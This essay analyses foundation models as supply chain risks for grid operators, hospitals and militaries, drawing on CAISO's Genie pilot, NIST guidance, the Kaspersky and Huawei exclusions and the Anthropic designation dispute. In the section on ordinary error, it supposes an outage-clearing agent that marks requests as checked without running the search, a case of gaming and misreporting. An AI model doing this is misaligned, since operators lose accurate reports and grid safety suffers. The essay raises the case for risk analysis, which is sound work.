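# What Makes a Foundation Model a Supply Chain Risk for Critical Institutions

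## How institutions depend on models, and what supply chain risk means

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that many users then adapt to many tasks. Well-known families include Claude, GPT and Gemini. Training one costs far more than most organizations can spend, so the hospitals, banks, grid operators, ministries and armed forces that use these models mostly get them from a provider. The provider trains the model and supplies it, either directly or through a cloud company. It can often restrict the model, replace it or stop supplying it, and the customer may have little say.

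An online shop can tolerate that, but a critical institution has to treat it as a security question. A critical institution is an organization whose failure for hours or days would harm public safety, the economy or defense. Security specialists call this kind of problem supply chain risk, which is the risk that a product fails or harms its user because of something the supplier did, something others did through the supplier, or something that happened to the supplier. They developed the concept for hardware and conventional software. It doesn't fit foundation models as well, because a foundation model is partly a product and partly a running service, and because nobody, including the provider, can fully predict what it will do.

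### What a grid operator does with a language model

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) balances electricity supply and demand for about 80% of the state. It also decides when power lines, transformers and generators may go out of service, for maintenance or after a fault. It handles hundreds of outages a day. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the work as mostly manual: staff in several departments read each request, look up past outages and operating procedures, enter figures into the grid software and calculate how the outage would affect reliability and the market.

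In 2025 CAISO began testing a tool called Genie that does some of the reading, though the operators still make the decisions. Genie runs on large language models, the foundation models that take in and produce text. One component picks out keywords from a request and its free-text notes, and flags discrepancies for a person to review. Another compares the request with old ones by equipment, location and procedure. A third drafts nightly summaries. Genie can also narrow several hundred documents down to the three relevant to the day's outages, and pick out the paragraphs that matter.

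That is roughly where language models sit in most infrastructure companies. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, sorts industrial systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Older predictive models, such as those trained to spot a failing generator, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at the top levels, sometimes on data that the company has exported from its control network. CISA and its partners add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Similarly, in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States,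 ruled out autonomous operation of the grid. PJM does use HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to review applications to connect new power plants.

A tool that selects documents for an operator can affect important decisions. When it picks three documents out of several hundred, it largely determines what the operator will read that morning. If a fourth document held the reason to keep a line in service, the operator never sees it, despite remaining formally in charge. CISA lists among the known risks that staff who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed.

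New York utilities use AI for inspections, outage modeling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). The state's Public Service Commission will require them to report on that use twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The regulators are worried about a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

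### Weights and the software around them

A grid operator that "uses a model" in fact uses several things at once, and different companies may own them.

The core of a foundation model is its weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that it learned in training and that determine how it computes its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Ordinary use does not change the weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, records undisputed evidence that a deployed copy of Anthropic's Claude is static and cannot degrade by itself. Anthropic also cannot patch it the way a software company patches a program, and has to train a new model to replace it.

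Ordinary software surrounds the weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the builder of an application places ahead of every request, such as an instruction to answer only from the operator's own procedures. Filters are separate programs that examine requests or answers and may block them. Tools let the model search records, run a calculation or send a message. With enough tools, the model can work as an agent and carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Hosting refers to whose computers all this runs on. The answers usually also depend partly on chance. CISA explains that engineers build randomness into language models, so the same request can produce a different answer the next day even though nobody has changed the system.

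A change in any of these parts can change what the operator sees on the screen. The lawsuit describes how much the parts surrounding the model can differ between two customers of one provider. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, safeguards monitor activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the real-time safeguard cannot intervene. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The usage policy is purely contractual, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. A hospital with a commercial subscription and a defense agency with Claude Gov therefore have quite different exposure to Anthropic.

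### Four ways of supply

Most of that difference comes from how the model reaches the customer. An institution can send requests to the provider's own online service. It can buy access from a third-party cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that runs a copy of the model in its own data centers. It can obtain closed weights, which the provider does not publish, and have them run inside the institution's own isolated network. Or it can download an open-weight model, which is available to anyone, and run it on its own machines.

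The table sets out who normally has which powers. Contracts can narrow these powers on paper, and the cloud arrangements vary a good deal.

| Way of supply | Who can read inputs | Who can change behavior | Who can stop service | Who can inspect the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own online service | Institution and provider | Provider, at any time; institution only through its own prompts and settings | Provider, at once | Provider |
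| Third-party cloud | Institution and cloud company; provider only if the arrangement allows it | Provider, by issuing a new version; cloud company, through filters, hosting and the choice of versions on offer | Cloud company, at once; provider, by withdrawing the model from the cloud | Provider; cloud company stores the files, usually under restrictions |
| Closed weights in the institution's isolated network | Institution and any contractor that runs the system for it | Institution, through prompts, filters and tools; provider only by delivering a new model that the institution installs | Institution; provider can end support and refuse new versions | Provider; institution holds a copy, but license terms or encryption may keep it from examining the weights |
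| Open weights run by the institution | Institution | Institution, including by further training | Institution | Anyone |

The isolated-network row is the best documented because the lawsuit depended partly on that arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role on the department's systems ends when it hands over the model to the department or its main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot see the prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. The department and the cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

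The provider has less remote control in each successive row of the table, but a copy of the weights still carries whatever training put into them, wanted or not. A frozen copy also becomes outdated as the provider releases newer models elsewhere. The last column is easy to overestimate, because weights are a long list of numbers and no one can read a model's behavior from them the way a programmer can read much of a program's behavior from its source code. Experts who hold the weights can still run useful experiments that outsiders cannot. How much open weights improve security is a separate question.

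Real arrangements do not always fit one row. Genie runs entirely in the data centers of its maker, the energy software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). OATI announced that it and CAISO would evaluate and select the AI models together. OATI therefore stands between whoever trained the underlying model and the people in the control room, and is the one that can alter the prompts, swap a component or switch the tool off. If the underlying model is open-weight, its original trainer has no control over Genie. If it is a closed model under license, the trainer could still refuse OATI the next version, which would affect CAISO even though CAISO did not sign the license.

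The same pattern is familiar from older supply chains, where a buyer can see and control less with each step away from its direct suppliers. CISA therefore tells infrastructure companies to ask their vendors where the AI models in a product run, whether the product can work on the company's premises or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and under what conditions the company can turn the AI features off. These questions help a company work out which row of the table it is in, which it may not know if it bought a control system with AI already built in.

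### The NIST definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance on supply chain risk as Special Publication 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022). The current revision, from May 2022 with updates to November 2024, defines the risk as the "potential for harm or compromise" that may come from suppliers, their own supply chains, or their products and services. The harm occurs when a threat exploits a vulnerability in the product or in the chain that delivers it.

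A grid operator can fill in the parts of the definition one at a time, for example for an outage tool that depends on a provider's online service.

- The threat is whatever might set off the harm, say a storm that cuts power to the provider's data center.
- The vulnerability is the weakness that lets the threat do damage: the operator has no second model and no copy of this one.
- Likelihood is the probability that the threat exploits the vulnerability within a given period, for instance a year.
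- Impact is the degree of harm to the operator's mission, here the delay to several hundred outage requests and whatever follows from approving some of them in a hurry.

If the cause were a criminal gang locking the provider's computers for ransom rather than the storm, the vulnerability and the impact would be the same.

The framework from Boyens and colleagues covers threats regardless of motive. It includes adversarial threats such as malware, counterfeits, industrial espionage and foreign intelligence services, as well as non-adversarial ones: natural disasters, war, legal changes such as sanctions that cut off supply, and poor-quality products or services. Several of their examples involve no saboteur. In one, a contractor reuses vulnerable code and a breach follows. In another, an outage at a large cloud company disrupts several of a customer's suppliers at once, and then several of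 the customer's own operations.

The motive does change how analysts estimate likelihood. For an adversary, they look at capability and intent, and for everything else, they look at how often the event has happened before. The second method works well for floods but less well for foundation models, which have been in critical use for only a few years. Providers also replace the models every few months, so much of this short record concerns models no longer in service.

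The NIST text is about cybersecurity, and Boyens and colleagues state that they leave out many other aspects of supply chain management. A provider that drops an unprofitable product line is a borderline case in their framework, even though they list "supply disruption" as a threat and the customer loses the product all the same. The document is also only guidance, with no power to exclude a supplier. Laws that do have that power can be much narrower. The statute in the Anthropic case, for example, covers only what an "adversary" might do.

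### Four questions to ask about any supplied model

NIST's terms were made for all technology, from routers to ventilation systems. For foundation models they come down to four questions:

1. What can the provider do to the system?
2. Could the user notice?
3. What might move or compel the provider to do it?
4. How long could the institution manage without the model?

The vulnerability consists of what the provider can do and whether the user could notice. The provider's reasons for acting describe the threat and its likelihood. The best short measure of impact is how long an institution can keep operating through a disruption.

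The control table covers much of the question about power, but noticing that a model has changed is harder. A language model's answers normally vary, so a few odd ones don't show that the model has changed. A steady shift in quality may show up only if somebody has kept records and compares them, and many companies have not kept any. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what material an AI system took in, what it did, and why. A utility in that position could not tell whether the model or the workload had changed. The problem is not limited to AI. Boyens and colleagues warn that a supply chain vulnerability can take years to discover, and that even after an incident it may be difficult to say whether the supply chain was the cause.

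A provider can shape a customer's decisions without any hostile purpose, though sabotage tends to get more attention. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how this can happen to an armed force. The supplier writes use restrictions into the model or the contract, updates the model on its own schedule, and gains bargaining power because it could withdraw. It also holds records that the customer would need to find out why the model refused or altered something. Over the years, the customer's staff come to expect only what the product offers. The paper argues from concepts and one public dispute and has no measurements, so it does not establish how often this happens. But each step is ordinary business conduct, and none is specific to armies.

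Government compulsion is another risk. CISA reminds infrastructure companies that a foreign supplier is subject to a foreign government and may have to follow orders that go against its customers' interests. Even an honest, competent provider on friendly terms with the grid operator could be ordered to cut off service.

How long an institution could manage without the model depends mostly on the institution. Wei and Shu propose testing whether a military mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails a certification, and the same test works elsewhere. CAISO would plainly have passed in 2025, since its staff were still doing the job by hand while they tested Genie. If PJM lost HyperQ, its staff could presumably go back to checking the applications themselves. New power plants would wait longer for a connection, but customers would still have electricity.

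An institution can become less able to manage without a model even if the technology doesn't change. One that could have managed for months in its first year of using the model may manage for only two days by the fifth. Experienced people retire, the organization doesn't replace them because the model saves so much time, and the people who take over their work have never processed an outage request without it. CISA calls this skill erosion, and asks companies to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual work for every process that uses AI. This fallback becomes less reliable the longer staff go without practicing it.

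Supply chain risk depends on the combination of how much control the provider has over a tool, how much the institution relies on it, and whether the institution keeps records of what it did. A provider's complete control is a nuisance at worst if nobody would miss the tool for a month. It becomes a serious risk when the night shift cannot work without the tool and the company keeps no records of what it did, even if the provider has never given cause for complaint.

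### Ordinary error, misuse, and a model that nobody meant to misbehave

Two other kinds of trouble look similar from the control room. Language models make mistakes, and people misuse them.

NIST's wording does not clearly separate supply chain risk from ordinary error. Its list of threats includes poor quality, which read literally would cover every mistake by a purchased model and make the term useless. A workable distinction depends on who could have known about the fault and who can remove it. Suppose Genie sometimes invents the name of a transformer. This is ordinary error, because language models are known to fabricate, CAISO can measure how often it happens before relying on the tool, and a routine check against the equipment list will catch it. Now suppose the rate doubles overnight because a supplier has replaced the underlying model. The wrong answers look the same, but this is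 a supply chain risk because the supplier caused the increase and CAISO can neither see nor undo the change.

OATI wrote artificial test cases for Genie, and CAISO's operators tried out its four components one by one before combining them. Every weakness these tests revealed became a known error with a known remedy. A buyer that skips such tests cannot fairly blame the supply chain for faults that a week of trials would have revealed.

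Misuse by the institution's own staff is easier to distinguish from supply chain risk. Boyens and colleagues count insider threats as supply chain risk only when the insider works for a third party. By that definition, CAISO has a supply chain problem if an OATI employee quietly alters the prompts, but a personnel problem if its own employee uses Genie to cover up a botched approval. Some incidents are both. An engineer who pastes confidential network diagrams into a provider's online service has probably broken the company's rules, and the provider then controls what happens to the diagrams on its computers.

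The hard case is a model that misbehaves without anyone intending it to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records as undisputed that language models, including Claude, can give responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model works as an agent with little supervision. For example, an agent trained with rewards for finished work might be assigned to clear the day's outage requests. When the queue is very long, it might begin to mark requests as checked against the historical record without having run the search, though neither an attacker nor the provider intended this. The operator's tests would miss the behavior if none of them used a queue that long.

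By the distinction above, this is a supply chain risk. The cause is in the model's training, which the operator had no part in and cannot examine, and a lasting fix requires retraining the model. The risk counts even if the provider did nothing to the operator, because NIST's category of poor quality covers such cases, just as it would cover a foundry that unknowingly ships weak steel.

The operator can describe the threat, the vulnerability and the impact in some detail but has no good figure for the likelihood, because neither of NIST's two methods helps much. The first assesses an adversary's capability and intent, and here there is no adversary. The second uses the historical record, which covers only earlier models, and the next model will come from a new round of training and have its own faults. A law that recognizes supply chain risk only where there is an adversary would not cover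 this case, even though the unchecked requests would do the same damage to the grid as deliberate ones.

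## What the telecom and antivirus cases established

Governments faced similar decisions before foundation models existed. The two best-documented cases concern Kaspersky, a Moscow-based antivirus company, and Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment. In both, Western governments removed the supplier's products from important systems without publishing proof that the supplier had used them to do harm. Some of their reasoning also applies to foundation models.

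### Kaspersky and the reach of antivirus software

Antivirus software needs more access to a computer than almost any other program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the US Commerce Department document that banned Kaspersky's products, explains that such software works at the kernel level. A program running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can reach everything on the machine. Computers in Kaspersky's reporting network also sent the company data about suspicious files, and the company sent back updates, including new signatures, the patterns the software uses to recognize malware. Customers could not just cut the connection, because antivirus software without updates soon misses new threats.

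The uploads could cause trouble even when the software worked as designed. In 2017, Kaspersky acknowledged that its program had copied hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency from a home computer in 2014. The program had correctly detected them as malware. The company said it deleted the files and did not share them. American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian spies had used the software to find secret material.

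In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to begin removing Kaspersky products within 90 days. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), a ruling by the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit, recounts the department's reasons. The department was concerned that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks, and that anyone who took control of antivirus software would gain its privileges. Congress passed a broader ban in November, and the President signed it in December. It barred every federal body from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services from October 2018.

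Kaspersky sued, arguing that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids. The court found that Congress was protecting federal computers rather than punishing Kaspersky. Courthouse News quotes the court describing the ban as "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere." Tatel conceded that Congress could not know whether the products would have done damage if agencies had kept them, but held that it did not have to wait for provable harm. Kaspersky had suggested milder measures, such as the ordinary procedure for barring a contractor, but that would have stopped only new contracts and left the installed copies running.

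That description no longer fitted in 2024, when the Commerce Department extended the exclusion to everyone in the United States. The department barred new sales from July 20 and updates from September 29. The Bureau of Industry and Security focused on whether Russia could use the software strategically, for instance by having Kaspersky withhold signatures from chosen customers or pass details of their machines to hackers. It did not argue that the software was bad at catching viruses, and treated that question as irrelevant. The bureau also worried about "white labeling", where another company builds Kaspersky's code into its own product without the buyer knowing.

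Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify individuals, that it had safeguards against malicious code, and that it would accept further restrictions. The bureau answered that the company's leaders could change internal policies at will and that its engineers could build vulnerabilities into the source code, the human-readable text of a program. Kaspersky had already moved the processing of North American users' threat data to Switzerland. It had also opened what it calls transparency centers, the first in Zurich in 2018, where governments and business customers can examine its source code and updates. The centers are a larger concession than most software companies make, but inspecting one version of the software reveals little about the next update.

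It is established that the software had deep access, and Kaspersky did not dispute in the Commerce proceeding that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. It has not been established that the Russian state ever used that power through the company. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab pointed out that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. The D.C. Circuit did not test this question because it ruled at an early stage, when courts accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

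According to Digital Policy Alert's *BIS final decision to prohibit Kaspersky from providing products or services*, the bureau also put three Kaspersky companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms named in it, and accused them of collaborating with Russian military and intelligence. This accusation is stronger than the case made in the determination, which is based almost entirely on what Kaspersky could do rather than what it had done. The bureau's detailed answers to Kaspersky are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot evaluate them.

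In September 2024, shortly before the updates had to stop, Kaspersky's program removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had told customers by e-mail that UltraAV would take over their protection, but many had not understood that it would install automatically. Kaspersky presumably wanted to avoid leaving them unprotected. Still, the switch is the clearest public evidence of how much control the company had. It could remotely replace the most privileged program on a customer's machine, and it did so for commercial reasons, without an order from Moscow.

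### Huawei's code under inspection

The British government tried inspecting Huawei's products before excluding them. From November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury examined the Huawei products that British telecom companies used. Huawei owned the center, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes several safeguards. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, the accountants Ernst & Young audited the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led on technical matters. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

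The center had 39 staff at the end of 2019. That year it completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of whole deployments, including early 5G radio equipment, and met the goal of examining every relevant product at least once every two years. This was probably the most thorough public inspection any government has made of one foreign supplier.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, concluded that the arrangement had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. By 2018 the Oversight Board was offering only "limited assurance", and a year later it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised.

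One problem was the quality of the code. Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* reports the board's count of copies of OpenSSL, a free library that programs use to encrypt communications. Huawei's software contained 70 complete copies from four versions, 304 partial copies from 14 versions, and fragments of ten more. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and repair every affected copy, and with several hundred copies they will probably miss some.

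The second problem was that the center could not be sure the code it examined was the code in the network. Engineers write source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the machine-readable file that the equipment runs. The center held the source code, while the telecom companies ran binaries that Huawei had built. To confirm that the two matched, the center had to build the same binary from its own copy of the source. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that the NCSC wanted repeatable builds for every product in use in Britain, so that the center could make this comparison routinely. Huawei was slow to provide them. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) eventually recorded progress on matching source to binary, in line with expectations, but no overall improvement in engineering quality during 2020.

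Limited assurance therefore reflected the quality of the software, not the work of the center, which the board considered competent and independent. The center had examined the software closely and found it too poorly made for anyone to vouch for over the long term. The board added in 2020 that this did not make British networks more vulnerable than they had been the year before.

Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board's 2019 report also did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) went further and claimed the report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors, meaning deliberately hidden ways in. That overstates what inspectors can establish, because in code this untidy a deliberate weakness could look just like one of the many careless ones. Huawei did accept the criticism of its engineering, and in its *Media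 Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* it promised an improvement program with an initial budget of $2 billion.

IT World Canada observed that the board also did not consider whether the Chinese government could use its national security law to make Huawei cooperate with intelligence agencies. This was Washington's main worry, and a code review by 39 engineers could not have resolved it.

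### What removal cost

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the country's networks but allow it a limited share of the rest. In July it reversed the decision, barring telecom companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordering them to remove what they had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

The reversal followed a change in American export rules rather than any new finding by the inspectors. In May 2020 the United States restricted the use of American technology to make chips for Huawei anywhere in the world. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. A third country's policy had made Huawei riskier for its British customers, whatever Huawei or Beijing intended. Oliver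 Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the year's decisions on Huawei would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

In 2018, the US Congress restricted federal purchases of Huawei equipment. It later created a program to help small carriers, many of them rural, replace what they had already installed, and set aside $1.9 billion for it. The carriers' approved claims came to nearly $5 billion, so for years the program could cover only about 40% of them, and some carriers kept running equipment that the government had declared a threat. Congress authorized the remaining $3 billion or so in December 2024.

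The European Union moved more slowly. According to ChinaFile's *The Future of Huawei in Europe* (2019), the EU's 2019 assessment of 5G risks warned of suppliers from countries without legislative or democratic checks and balances but did not name China. The measures that followed, known as the 5G toolbox, were voluntary. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making such rules binding in a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. The law firm Cobalt describes the proposal as a supply chain framework for all critical sectors, with particular attention to "non-technical" risks, which come from who controls a supplier rather than from flaws in its products.

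Under the original text, the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, list suppliers as high-risk because of their ties to that country, and identify the key assets that need protection (Mondaq, *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*). Mobile operators would have 36 months from the list's publication to remove the suppliers' components from those assets. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) puts the highest fines at 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

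The proposal is not yet law, and governments have been softening it. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* relays a Reuters report that governments want the deadline to depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives. At the end of November 2026 they reportedly dropped the power to designate countries, fearing Chinese retaliation. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban their equipment. Huawei is likely to remain exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The framework covers information technology in 18 sectors, so in principle it could reach a foundation model used in a hospital or a power company, but the mandatory removals concern telecom networks.

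### The shared argument and its critics

The two cases rest on much the same argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The product gives its supplier, or whoever controls the supplier, the access needed to do serious harm.
2. The customer cannot reliably check what the product does now or will do after the next update.
3. A government with hostile interests can legally compel the supplier to help it.
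4. If misuse comes to light, the customer cannot remove the product quickly.
5. So the customer should exclude the supplier before there is proof of misuse.

The first three premises are strong for Kaspersky, but the fourth is not. Agencies got 90 days to begin removing its software, and American consumers had about a hundred days from the announcement before updates stopped. The Huawei case rests mostly on the fourth premise, because replacing radio equipment across a country takes years. But equipment that is harder to remove needs a longer deadline, which leaves the country exposed for longer to a risk its own government has called unacceptable.

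Chinese critics, including People's Daily Online in *EU's 'de-risking' from China* (2026), see "protectionist tendencies" in the European drafts. Huawei's two main Western rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, are European and do stand to gain. British inspectors never published comparable reports on those two, so the public doesn't know how their code would have fared in Banbury. This leaves a real gap in the case against Huawei's engineering, but it doesn't affect the argument about legal compulsion, and a protectionist motive doesn't rule out a real risk. The operators who would have to buy from the rivals object mainly to the cost. Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) reports that the heads of 17 operators warned that removals could use up the money for new networks and disrupt service.

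A different complaint is guilt by nationality. In Xinhua's *China's int'l trade promotion body voices opposition to EU's cybersecurity act revision* (2026), a Chinese trade official objects that the draft ties cybersecurity risk to a company's national background. The usual answer is that the third premise doesn't depend on any wrongdoing by the company. An expert told Congress that Kaspersky could give Russia access without any "willful complicity", simply because of Russian surveillance law. But many democracies, including the United States, also have laws that compel companies to assist intelligence agencies, so the premise also requires a judgment that a particular government would use its power against a particular customer. American rules make that judgment through a list of foreign adversaries. If the EU drops country designations, its regulators will still have to make it, only less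 openly. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, has criticized the change, saying that not naming adversaries weakens the EU's influence.

Nationality is also a poor guide to accidents. CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, is an American company.

The lack of evidence is harder to answer. Tatel replied that a government may act on a "not insignificant probability" of grave harm, which seems right for a customer choosing its own software. Switching antivirus products costs little, and good alternatives exist. His argument weakens as exclusion becomes more expensive or binds people other than the government. Because espionage is secret, the absence of a public case proves little, but that reasoning would also prevent any supplier from ever clearing itself. A fair procedure would at least let the supplier see the reasons and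 answer them. The Commerce Department gave Kaspersky that chance in 2023 and 2024, though the public saw only part of the exchange.

### Applying the argument to models

The antivirus comparison fits best when an institution gives an agent broad permissions and runs it through the provider's online service. The provider then receives the institution's data and can change the software at any time, and the agent can use its permissions to act on the institution's systems. A hospital that lets such an agent read and edit patient records takes on much of the risk that worried the bureau about Kaspersky. The comparison is much weaker for a chatbot with no access to records.

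The problem of white labeling also applies to foundation models. A grid operator that buys a tool like Genie without knowing which company trained the model inside it would have difficulty obeying a ban that names a provider.

The access premise largely fails for a copy of the weights in an isolated network, because the copy sends nothing to the provider and, as in the Anthropic case, the provider has no way to reach it. Kaspersky's ordinary product always remained within its maker's reach, since an antivirus program depends on a stream of new signatures and cutting it off from its maker ruins it. A model, however, works as well as before when it is cut off from its provider, and only gradually falls behind newer ones.

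Isolation weakens the third premise too. A government can order a provider to read customers' requests or stop an online service, but the provider cannot carry out such an order on a copy it doesn't control. The government could only have the provider put something into the weights before delivery or in the next version.

Models are less opaque than Huawei's equipment in one respect and much more opaque in another. Huawei took years to match what the evaluators examined with what the customer ran. For model weights, this can take minutes, because both sides can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, and compare the results. This works only if the institution, or someone it trusts, has the file, and the customer of an online service doesn't have it.

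The fingerprint cannot explain what the file contains. Inspectors in Banbury could count copies of OpenSSL because source code is written for people to read, but model weights are not compiled from readable source code. The nearest equivalent is the training data and training code, and reading those would not reveal exactly what the model had learned. An inspector also could not realistically repeat the build. Training again would cost about as much as the first time and, because training involves chance, would normally produce a somewhat different model. An inspector therefore has to rely on testing the model's behavior and experimenting with its weights, and these methods are less mature than those the British center used. Even with full access to readable code and nine years of practice, that center could give only limited assurance.

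Institutions have the most control over the outcome at the removal stage. Replacing a model requires no physical work on masts, and an institution that has kept its prompts, tests and manual procedures in order could switch within weeks. One whose staff can no longer do the work without the model is closer to a rural carrier waiting for money to replace its equipment. The telecom cases suggest finding out which position the institution would be in before it signs a contract, while leaving is still easy.

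The British findings may be the more useful precedent for models because they did not depend on anyone's loyalties. The NCSC found "serious and systematic defects" in how Huawei made software, and a telecom company would have had to manage those defects even if Huawei had been British. The argument that a government could legally compel a provider to act against its customers applies much less when the provider is domestic and the customer is its own government.

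## Must the provider be hostile? The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, declared the American company Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department based its case on Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for two purposes, not on any foreign tie. A federal court in California has since held that a supplier must be hostile to count as a supply chain risk under one statute, while the D.C. Circuit has held that a different statute does not require hostility.

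### From contract talks to designation

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack and launch the strike by itself. The Pentagon did not object at first. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

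That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this general policy by ordering that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

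Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to supply what the government considers essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

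The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and announced that no company working with the military could do business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed him to order that boycott.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The only analysis behind it was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote the day before, while he was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. Michael called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic could disable it or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. In his account, the risk grew during the talks as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the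 law, asked for what he called an approval role in operations, became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned how the military was using Claude. On March 4, Michael e-mailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under one of them directly to the D.C. Circuit. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The litigation database Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict". The department reaffirmed its decision in early June, as Miller (2026) reported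 in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1.

### The two statutory definitions

Both statutes let an agency exclude a supplier when this is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But they define supply chain risk differently.

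| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Whose acts count | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Which acts count | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
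| Target | A national security system, from design to maintenance | Covered information technology, from design to retirement |
| Aim or effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute has no such requirement | The agency must give it, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
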